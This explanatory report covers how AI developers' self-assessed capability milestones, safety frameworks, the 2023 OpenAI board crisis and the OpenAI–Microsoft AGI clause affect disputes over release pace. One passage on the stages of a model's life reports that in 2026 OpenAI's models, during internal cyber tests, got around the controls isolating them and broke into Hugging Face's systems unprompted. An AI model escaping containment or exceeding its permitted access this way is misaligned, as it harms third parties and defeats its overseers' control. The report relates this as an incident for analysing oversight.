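# How AI Companies' Internal Capability Milestones Affect Disputes over the Pace of Release

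## What an internal capability milestone is and who decides the pace of release

An internal capability milestone is a level of ability that an AI developer says its own system has reached, and that the developer judges first or alone. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train and test a frontier model (a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time) before any customer, regulator or rival can try it. During that time the company knows things about the model that nobody else does, and it can publish all, some or none of them. People who disagree about pacing (deliberate limits on how fast more capable models are trained, used or released) then have to argue from what the company chose to disclose.

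### Four kinds of milestone

The simplest kind of milestone is a research result, meaning a claim that a system does something better than any earlier one. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced the language model GPT-2 with a table of such results. GPT-2 scored 63.24% on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, and the previous record was 59.23%. Anyone who has the model can repeat such a measurement.

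A company may also report that a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the company decided in advance would trigger safeguards or a halt. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the top cybersecurity level in the company's safety policy.

A company may also declare that it has met a goal on its own roadmap. Anthropic (2026) introduced a public roadmap for its safety work, with targets that it grades itself on and does not regard as hard commitments. In April it announced that it had achieved two of them. One was to launch a set of ambitious research projects, and after launching them the company replaced that goal with more detailed ones. These targets concern safety work, but a company that sets a date for an AI system able to do a researcher's job likewise writes the goal and decides what counts as meeting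 it.

A contract can also give a milestone legal force, so that a judgement about a model's ability affects who gets paid. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, a major investor, once made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

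### The stages of a model's life

A developer first trains a model, then deploys it internally for its own staff to use, often to write code or run experiments. Some models then go only to chosen partners in a restricted release, and most eventually reach any customer in a general release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, uses three broader stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment.

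"Deployment pace" can mean the speed of any of these steps, and people who call for a slower pace often don't specify which one they mean. A developer could withhold a model from customers for six months while its staff used that model to build the next. The public would see a delay, but frontier capabilities would advance as fast as before. A company can also stop a training run while it continues to sell an existing model. OpenAI made four separate decisions about pace with Astra: it paused some training for two weeks, held back certain larger runs for longer, delayed the release, and then planned to give the strongest cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first.

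A model can do considerable harm before outsiders have it. People long assumed otherwise, so release was the step that drew the most attention. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how, during internal cybersecurity tests in 2026, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives grades. Such a rule would govern the speed of training itself.

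### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic piloted the first in September 2023. It was based on the if-then commitment, which requires the company to add stated protections if a model exceeds a stated level of ability. The idea is appealing because people can settle the terms before any particular model's costs and launch date depend on them.

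The steps are easiest to follow in an example. This one comes from the biological and chemical part of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025):

1. Threat: a person with only basic technical training makes a known biological or chemical weapon with a model's help.
2. Threshold: the model gives such a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI labels this level "High".
3. Test: experts devise questions and tasks that run from the first idea for a biological weapon to its release. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker would try to get past refusals.
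4. Required safeguards: the company must secure the model against theft, and must have protections against misuse in place before outsiders get access.
5. Decision: an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

The level above "High" is "Critical", which requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

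The second and third steps depend heavily on judgement. "Meaningful" help has no unit of measurement. OpenAI sets score levels on its automated tests that indicate a model may have reached the milestone, but it bases the finding on what it calls "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so two honest reviewers could disagree about the same scores.

Frameworks also differ in whether they set conditions for halting deployment, development or both. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the policies of twelve companies. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. The last two groups only partly overlapped. Amazon and xAI, for example, had conditions for halting deployment but not development. Some of these policies, including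 Anthropic's, have since changed.

### Showing an ability and failing to rule it out

Showing that a model can do something is much easier than showing that it cannot. Suppose the model's true ability on some scale is *c*, the threshold is *T*, and the best performance testers drew out is *L*. The model can do at least as well as it did in the test, so *L* ≤ *c*. If *L* reaches *T*, the model has crossed the threshold. If *L* falls short, *c* may still reach *T*, because a better prompt, better tools or more attempts might have drawn out more. Showing that the model has not crossed the threshold requires an argument that its ability has an upper limit below *T*, which a test score alone does not provide.

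OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on a model's capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability and that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

Developers can partly avoid this problem. Under an older version of its policy, Anthropic treated failure at an easier, earlier checkpoint as proof that a model had not passed the threshold for autonomous AI research. This reasoning is sound as long as models fail the easier task. Once they pass it, the developer loses this easy way to show that a model is safe, though passing doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

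Developers have responded with a rule-out standard, under which they treat a threshold as crossed unless tests can show that it has not been. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against weapons-related misuse than it was sure the model needed, and kept the right to relax them if further study showed that the model was below the threshold. OpenAI applied the same standard to Astra, writing on 7 August 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. Twenty-five days later it wrote that Astra met that level, and described working attacks that the model had built against a well-protected browser and operating system. Both statements can trigger the same safeguards, but only the second is good evidence of what the model can do.

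The inequality above assumes that a high test score means a high level of the dangerous ability, but tests are only stand-ins for that ability. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. The company could therefore no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to make a strong case that it was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models become available before such studies finish. Anthropic calls this condition a "zone of ambiguity" and concludes that doubt is reason enough for a company to add its own safeguards, but a weak case for asking competitors or governments to act as well.

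### Who holds which lever

Management decides whether to launch a model. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision to release and accepts any remaining risk. The company's Safety Advisory Group can recommend against a launch but cannot block it. Leadership appoints the group's members and may decide without the group.

A board of directors has authority over management but usually acts later. OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can demand reports and review decisions, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. It can also dismiss the chief executive, as it did with Sam Altman in November 2023, though that is a drastic way to settle a launch date. Directors learn about a model largely from management, so how well they can use their formal power over a milestone depends on the quality of the reports they receive.

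Investors seldom vote on a launch, but they can influence it by attaching conditions to their money or declining to invest more. A developer that must pay for computing long before a model earns anything has to keep them willing to fund it.

Governments can require companies to define risk thresholds. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large frontier developer must publish and comply with a framework that describes how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. In both cases, the company still decides where to set the thresholds or tiers. Governments also get information by less formal means. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official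 told reporters OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra.

### Opposite readings of the same milestone

The same new capability can be a reason to delay a release and a reason to speed it up. If a model can find unknown flaws in well-protected software, people worried about attackers will want it held back until its safeguards are strong, while people worried about the flaws will want those who can repair them to get it soon, before other developers' models let attackers find the same flaws. OpenAI has made both arguments, sometimes in the same document. Its October 2026 policy paper calls for pacing the frontier and also describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. When OpenAI limited Astra's cybersecurity functions, it acknowledged that the limits would also stop some legitimate work by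 agencies and businesses to fix their own systems, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

Revenue also favours release, since a company can charge for an ability only after customers can use it. National advantage does too. If a domestic company has reached some level first, an official may see every month of delay as helping a foreign rival. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the policy climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. OpenAI's framework also takes competition into account. It allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and that its own protections remain stronger than the rival's.

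None of the parties is neutral, and the developer is the least neutral. It gains from overstating a model's capabilities when it wants capital, customers or recruits, and even a warning that the model is dangerous advertises how capable it is. It gains from understating them when crossing a threshold would mean expensive safeguards, a missed launch or attention from regulators. It can also change the rule instead of the finding. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* made that kind of charge in 2025, around the time Claude Opus 4 came out. Anthropic says it revised its policy in 2026 because the highest levels of the old one demanded protections no company could build alone, and it preferred to say so before reaching them. A policy rewritten shortly before it would constrain the company deserves suspicion, but some commitments really are impossible to keep,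 and the timing alone does not show whether the company is evading a commitment or admitting that it can't be met.

### GPT-2, an early case

*OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) suggested that OpenAI's decision to slow work on Astra might be the first time a leading lab had slowed down because of its own model's abilities. That may be true of development, but OpenAI had slowed a release for the same reason seven years earlier, with a model that is very weak by present standards.

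On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text to predict the next word. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In the same post, OpenAI declined to release the full model because it feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It gave researchers a technical paper and a much smaller version instead. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

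Outsiders could see little beyond the benchmark scores and some samples that OpenAI had chosen by hand. The company said that it usually took a few tries to get a good sample, and that on familiar subjects about half the attempts were reasonable. But the decision depended on how useful the full model would be to a propagandist, and nobody could test that without the model.

In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, in which it would publish a family of models gradually, from smaller to larger, and study the effects at each step. It released a version with 345 million parameters to the public and gave the two larger ones to partners in AI and security research. The considerations it listed for this step included how easily people could generate coherent text with each size and how soon others would build the same thing. It judged that many groups could already train a model like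 the 345-million-parameter one.

Others soon matched the largest version too. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model, and that two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modelling had replicated GPT-2 that August. OpenAI's decision to withhold the model had irritated many researchers, though a few followed its example. OpenAI noted in its six-month review that the University of Washington and Allen Institute researchers behind GROVER, a similar model, had withheld their large versions, and that Hugging Face had decided not to release the large GPT-2 model.

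OpenAI found no malicious use of the versions then available, but this doesn't show whether the caution was necessary, because OpenAI had not yet released the version that worried it most. It released the full model in November 2019, nine months after announcing it. Other developers had released larger models by then, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

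## The Q* report and the firing of Sam Altman in 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples, and Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* calls the announcement "strikingly vague". By the following Tuesday Altman had his job back. The next day a news report offered the explanation that the board had not given. It said that OpenAI's researchers had made a discovery that frightened them and had warned the directors about it. Outsiders arguing over GPT-2 had at least some benchmark scores and samples to examine, but for the new system, called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), they had only the claims of anonymous sources.

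### What Reuters reported

Reuters reported on 22 November 2023 that several OpenAI staff researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery that they said could threaten humanity (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023, *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*). Two unnamed sources described the letter as one factor on a longer list of grievances, which included concern that OpenAI was commercialising its advances before it understood the consequences.

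The reporters acknowledged that they had not seen the letter, that the researchers said to have written it had not replied to them, and that they could not verify what Q* could do. The reporters' sources did not specify which dangers the letter described.

The reported ability was modest. One source said the new model, given vast computing resources, could solve certain mathematical problems at the level of grade-school students, but did not name a test or give a score. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI board’s ouster of Sam Altman followed potential AGI breakthrough* (2023) pointed out that systems already on the market could solve such problems, so anything new about Q* had to be in its method, which nobody described.

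Some people inside OpenAI nevertheless thought Q* could be a breakthrough on the way to AGI. The language models of 2023 worked by predicting the next word, and they could answer the same question differently each time. This variation matters little in an essay, but a math problem of the kind at issue has one right answer, and a model that reliably found it might be reasoning. Researchers hoped that such a model could eventually do original science. A pocket calculator also gets arithmetic right, but, as Hetzner explained in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (2023), it follows programmed steps, whereas a neural network has to learn from data. The excitement was mostly based on a forecast of where the method might lead, and nobody outside OpenAI could check the forecast or the reported results.

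Altman had added to the speculation the day before his dismissal, when he said at a summit in San Francisco that he had been in the room for a major discovery four times in OpenAI's history, most recently "in the last couple weeks". Both Hetzner's article and the Reuters story placed this remark beside the news about Q*. But Altman did not name a system, and he had an ordinary reason to talk up progress because investors were preparing to buy OpenAI shares at a valuation of $86 billion.

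### The dispute over the letter

Almost immediately, The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023) published a contrary account from a person familiar with the matter, who said that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough and that research progress had played no part in the firing.

The same item carried a statement from OpenAI about a message that Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, had sent to staff. The first version of the Reuters story said Murati told employees that a letter about Q* "precipitated the board's actions". OpenAI's spokesperson replied that Murati had told employees what the media reports were about without commenting on their accuracy. OpenAI thus denied only that Murati had confirmed the story, though The Verge presented the statement as a refutation. The statement left open whether the letter existed and whether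 Q* worked. The Reuters text as updated on 23 November no longer contains the word "precipitated". It cites one source for the claim that Murati's message acknowledged a project called Q* and a letter, and prints OpenAI's version next to it.

A week later, two people familiar with the board's thinking gave a similar denial in The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023), and added that it wasn't clear anyone had ever written a letter. The number of sources doesn't settle the matter, because two anonymous sources described the letter and at most three disputed it, and one person may have given the denial to both outlets. None of these reports included the letter itself.

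### What the witnesses said under oath

Better evidence came from Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit Elon Musk filed in 2024 alleging that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left in 2018, and later started a competitor, xAI. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was dishonest, so they questioned the people who had removed him.

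Helen Toner, one of the four directors who signed the dismissal, testified that the board dismissed Altman over "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause", as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). The pattern concerned Altman's honesty, his candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. Toner said the process began when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, came to her with his concerns.

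Sutskever had set out those concerns in a 52-page memo for the three independent directors, Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he accused Altman on the memo's first page of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to make the discussions "disappear".

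The memo's evidence was mostly second-hand. Sutskever testified that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and that he had not checked her accounts with the other people involved because it "didn't occur" to him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also said the board's process was rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience.

Murati described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related", according to Peters in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*. Yet her most concrete example was about safety, so management and safety complaints at OpenAI evidently overlapped. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. She asked Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer,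 but his account did not match Altman's, so she sent the model through the review to be safe. When asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she said no.

McCauley's deposition gives the fullest list of incidents. Heath, in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes her agreeing that each of these had counted in the decision:

- Altman's slowness over adding an AI safety expert to the board, though McCauley put this in her own words, saying that the failure to add one "exacerbated our concerns";
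- his statement that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4;
- his failure to disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without review by the joint safety board;
- his failure to tell the board before OpenAI released ChatGPT;
- his claim that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board;
- his claim that the legal department had exempted another model, GPT-4 Turbo, from safety review.

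The questioning lawyer supplied most of the wording, and McCauley mostly answered "yes", so the list is better evidence of which incidents mattered to her than of exactly what happened in each.

Altman testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He said there had been "a breakdown of trust" and a big difference of opinion, and he called the episodes "misunderstandings".

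Most of these people had a personal stake in the dispute. Murati and Sutskever had both founded their own AI companies by then, and Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which he thought was probably paying his legal fees. Their accounts agree partly because Murati supplied information to Sutskever, who supplied it to the directors. These interests and the shared source make the testimony weaker evidence of what Altman did. They matter much less for explaining why the directors fired him, because that depends on what the directors believed at the time.

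On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint. No court has decided whether Altman misled his board.

### A dispute about being told

Former directors described in testimony a board that kept learning things late, or from somebody other than the chief executive, whereas in the popular story the directors learned a secret and acted on it. Toner said that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised because she was "used to the board not being very informed", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field in their live coverage of the trial. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the whole board "voiced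 extreme concern" about a release without "any semblance of board communication", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but on this point her account matches those of Toner and McCauley.

Three of the incidents on McCauley's list concerned the safety board. The safety board could inform a release decision only if it reviewed the model first, and the directors could oversee this process only if someone told them when a model had been released before review. In the Indian case, as McCauley understood it, OpenAI's model was in use before the joint safety board had reviewed it, and Altman did not tell the directors. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment among the red flags that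 led to the firing. These concerns did not depend on GPT-4 being dangerous or having abilities unknown to the public.

Musk's side paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofit governance. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to Piedmont Exedra. That seems right, since a model that happens to be safe gives directors no reason to expect that the next one will be reviewed. But the assumption is doubtful. Matching details suggest that GPT-4 Turbo is the model Murati described, and if so, she made sure that it went through the safety board. Sutskever, whose memo raised the same incident, testified that he didn't know whether it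 had.

Altman was not evading a rigorous safety procedure. Toner called building AI models "more like alchemy than chemistry" and said there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety. She described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

### How staff and Microsoft reversed the decision

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November and named Murati interim chief executive. They had succeeded legally, but over the weekend they lost the support of nearly everyone they needed to run the company.

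Murati, whose complaints had helped lead to the firing, came to oppose it. She testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, she and other executives told the directors at one meeting that the executive team would quit unless the board explained itself or resigned within 30 minutes. The directors instead replaced her with an outsider, Emmett Shear. They said in a statement that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but still gave the public no examples. Toner complained at the trial that Murati had never told her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to the firing.

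Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman, and more than 750 of roughly 770 signed a letter threatening to accept. Murati's name was first on the letter. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he had changed sides because he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed". There were also financial reasons to settle. The planned share sale stopped when Altman left and resumed once he was returning. In a text exchange that included Nadella and Altman, OpenAI's chief operating officer wrote that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares included.

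Some of the directors were prepared to let OpenAI collapse. Sutskever recalled that when executives warned that the company would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied, in effect, that this would be consistent with its mission. Even if she was right about the mission, Nadella's offer meant that OpenAI's work would have continued without the company. The same researchers would have carried it on at Microsoft, a much larger company that already held contractual rights to OpenAI's models and where these directors had no authority. For a board that wanted to slow the technology down, this would probably have been worse than leaving Altman in place.

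Sutskever testified that the directors also held a call that weekend with Dario and Daniela Amodei, the leaders of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side had contacted the other first. He opposed the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", but the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

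The directors never ordered anyone to delay a model, so the episode does not prove that no board can slow an AI company, though it is often treated as proof. They removed a popular chief executive without warning, and without reasons that staff could weigh, when a rich partner was ready to employ everybody. Staff would have had far less to accept if the board had ordered one release held until a review was complete. Murati did roughly that by herself when she sent the disputed model to the safety board, and nobody threatened to resign over it. Still, future directors considering dismissing a chief executive over safety now know how staff and an investor can respond. The board that followed may also have been less inclined to try. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

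### Did the board see a breakthrough and act?

Q* explains Altman's firing only if OpenAI had a result that its researchers considered a breakthrough, and the directors knew about it, judged it dangerous, and dismissed him for that reason.

Some such result probably existed, since the Reuters sources described it and OpenAI did not deny it in its statement. It is unknown how large a step it was, because the public account relies on one person's description of results in grade-school mathematics.

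Resolving the dispute over the letter would not establish what the directors knew about Q*. Sutskever was chief scientist and sat on the board, so at least one director could have known about Q* even if the letter never existed. If the letter were found, it would show only that the directors had received a warning.

There is almost no evidence that the directors judged Q* dangerous. Tong and colleagues reported fear among the researchers, not the directors. The directors certainly did see an earlier major advance, GPT-4, before the public did. OpenAI demonstrated it to them in the summer of 2022, and Toner testified that D'Angelo then began taking his duties more seriously because the technology seemed to be advancing. The directors spent the following months discussing conflicts of interest and new board members, and did not try to remove anyone over what they had seen.

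The weakest claim is that Q* caused Altman's firing. The best evidence for it is timing, since Altman spoke of a recent discovery on the same Thursday that the directors signed his dismissal. But Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". A vote became possible after several directors left in quick succession, which explains the timing without Q*.

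The board that took over reached a similar conclusion. In Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024), its members cited a review which found that the firing did not arise from concerns over the pace of AI development. OpenAI had commissioned the review, and the finding suited the company. Zilis testified that the law firm that conducted it had not told the public what really happened, and McCauley doubted that Bret Taylor, one of the two directors who oversaw the work, could be impartial about Altman. But when Toner resigned in November 2023, she also said that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, not a desire to slow OpenAI's work. Their agreement on this point is more credible because the old and new boards disagreed bitterly about Altman.

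The court unsealed only parts of the depositions, so Q* could still have played a minor role. The available record suggests instead that the directors dismissed Altman because they no longer believed what he told them, including about releases and safety reviews. Expectations about the capability of later systems also played a part. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher".

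## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft, and what investors are told

When Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff in November 2023, it already had a licence to OpenAI's models, but only for technology short of AGI. From 2019 to 2026, a judgement about how capable OpenAI's systems were could therefore change what Microsoft had the right to sell and, under the later terms, how long OpenAI had to pay it. The companies revised this arrangement, usually known as the AGI clause, several times before dropping it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the successive wordings, mostly from OpenAI's own announcements.

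### From the charter to the profit test

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, before Microsoft invested. The charter's definition of AGI explained the company's mission. No payment depended on it, so nobody had to settle which kinds of "economically valuable work" counted, or how OpenAI would show that a system was better than people at most of them.

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI wrote that it needed a lot of capital for computing power, and that building a product, the obvious way to cover the cost, would change its focus. It would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. A system that counted as AGI would fall outside the licence. Willison describes a stronger effect, in which Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would become null and void, but the 2019 wording limits only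 what OpenAI would license and does not mention taking back older models.

OpenAI did not say in that passage who would decide whether it had reached AGI. In 2025 it wrote that outsiders would "now" verify its declaration of AGI, which implies that it could previously declare AGI alone. Microsoft could presumably have gone to court, but the public wording gave it no procedure for objecting. The finance columnist Matt Levine joked about this in 2023, imagining that OpenAI built a superintelligence, paid its investors the limited return they had agreed to and said "bye", leaving them with "no legal recourse".

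The next version of the clause is known only from press reports. In December 2024 The Information described an undisclosed 2023 agreement, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits were about $100 billion, according to the documents.

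### The expert panel and the end of the clause

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its owners' profits. Microsoft supported the change, which left it with roughly 27% of the new corporation, worth about $135 billion. Under a new agreement between the two companies, OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025).

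If the panel agreed, the companies' revenue sharing would end. Microsoft would also lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its cloud service, Azure, would no longer be the only one offering OpenAI's models through an API. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, and to models meant only for research or internal deployment, would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. But Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's other models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, so a declaration could no longer end its access to the technology it was selling.

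A declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have benefited Microsoft in one way, by lifting limits on the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI itself with OpenAI's intellectual property. The limits were well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models, so they probably mattered little at first.

Fortune reported that Microsoft's shares rose about 2% on the news. The rise can't be attributed to the panel, because investors also learned that day about Microsoft's stake and OpenAI's commitment to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

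On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, were unchanged. They did not publish the definition then or the previous October, so outsiders could not tell whether the panel would apply the charter's wording, the profit test or something else.

Two months later the companies changed the terms again. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a revenue share. It kept its licence to models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively. Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Verge agreed. That is clearly right about the payments but less certain for the research rights,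 which the terms Willison quotes do not mention.

| Version | Who could declare AGI, and who could contest it | What a declaration would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Charter, 2018 | No procedure | No licence or payment |
| Licence, 2019 | Apparently OpenAI alone; no published way to contest | OpenAI could keep AGI out of Microsoft's licence |
| Agreement of 2023, as reported | Judge not reported; a declaration had to meet the profit test | Microsoft would lose rights, but only once OpenAI's systems could earn early investors their maximum return |
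| October 2025 | OpenAI declares; expert panel confirms or refuses | Revenue sharing and Microsoft's exclusivity end, and its research rights may end early; it keeps models and products through 2032 |
| February 2026 | Same as October 2025 | Same as October 2025 |
| April 2026 | Payments need no declaration | No effect on payments; Microsoft's exclusivity has already ended |

### What each test rewarded

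Under the 2019 licence, OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. The charter's definition was loose enough that the two companies could argue opposite sides about the same model. OpenAI had a strong reason not to abuse its position, since it relied on Microsoft for money and computing power, but that reason would have weakened as OpenAI found other suppliers.

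The licence could also have slowed deployment. If OpenAI had built a system it thought too powerful to sell, it could have called the system AGI and owed its largest commercial partner no access to it. OpenAI could have used the same power simply to get better terms, and an outsider would have had trouble telling which motive it had.

The profit test protected Microsoft from an early declaration, but it didn't measure ability. An assistant with enough subscribers might pass, even though a much more capable system that could do most scientific jobs would fail if it cost more to run than customers would pay. Because profit also depends on costs, a fall in chip prices could allow a model to pass without any change in what it could do.

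The test still required judgement. It reportedly required that systems be able to generate the profits, not that they had already done so, and it set no period. A business that could earn $100 billion in two years is very different from one that would need twenty. The test also favoured release, because actual sales are the best evidence of earning power. A developer that held back a dangerous model would have had little evidence beyond a forecast.

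An expert panel has less reason than either company to give a biased answer. This panel could reject a premature claim, but it could act only after OpenAI declared AGI. If OpenAI had reached AGI and kept quiet, perhaps to avoid attention from regulators, Microsoft had no published way to ask the panel for a ruling. The announcement also did not cover who would choose the experts or what access they would have to OpenAI's systems.

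The money at stake still gave OpenAI a reason to press its case. If it owed Microsoft, hypothetically, a net $5 billion a year, convincing the panel a year sooner that it had reached AGI would have saved it that amount. OpenAI would therefore have wanted to show the panel its model at its most capable, though its safety framework could have given it reasons to play down the same model's dangerous abilities.

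### Why the companies removed the trigger

In February, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the AGI definition and process were unchanged. In April, they announced terms under which payments no longer depended on either. The statements that Willison collected don't include either company's reasons for the change, so any explanation of it is inference.

The terms suggest one explanation for why the companies chose a date and a cap over another refinement of the clause. By October 2025 they had already moved Microsoft's most valuable rights, those to models and products, outside the clause. Only exclusivity, research and the date on which payments would stop were still in dispute. Keeping the clause to settle these would have meant maintaining a secret definition of AGI and a panel whose ruling could shift billions of dollars. Even a refined clause would have required someone to decide whether AGI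 had been reached, and a date and a cap avoided that question.

In April, Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology without waiting for AGI, which left OpenAI free to license the technology to others. Microsoft also accepted a cap on its payments from OpenAI. In return, Microsoft no longer had to pay OpenAI a revenue share, and OpenAI could not end its own payments early by announcing that it had reached AGI.

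Plans for a stock market listing may also have influenced the April terms. OpenAI announced its draft paperwork for a listing six weeks later, and people buying shares would want to know how long a large payment would last. It would have been awkward to tell them that the answer depended on experts agreeing that the company had built AGI. This explanation is plausible, but neither company has published a statement that supports it.

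Ending the clause made OpenAI's statements about AGI a little easier to believe, since declaring AGI would no longer cut its payments to Microsoft. But OpenAI still has other reasons to suggest that it is close to AGI. It can also now declare AGI without the panel, which had gaps but provided an outside check.

### Two companies prepare to sell shares

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each took a first formal step towards an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. OpenAI announced its own confidential draft on 8 June and said it had not decided on timing, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*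 (Wehner, 2026).

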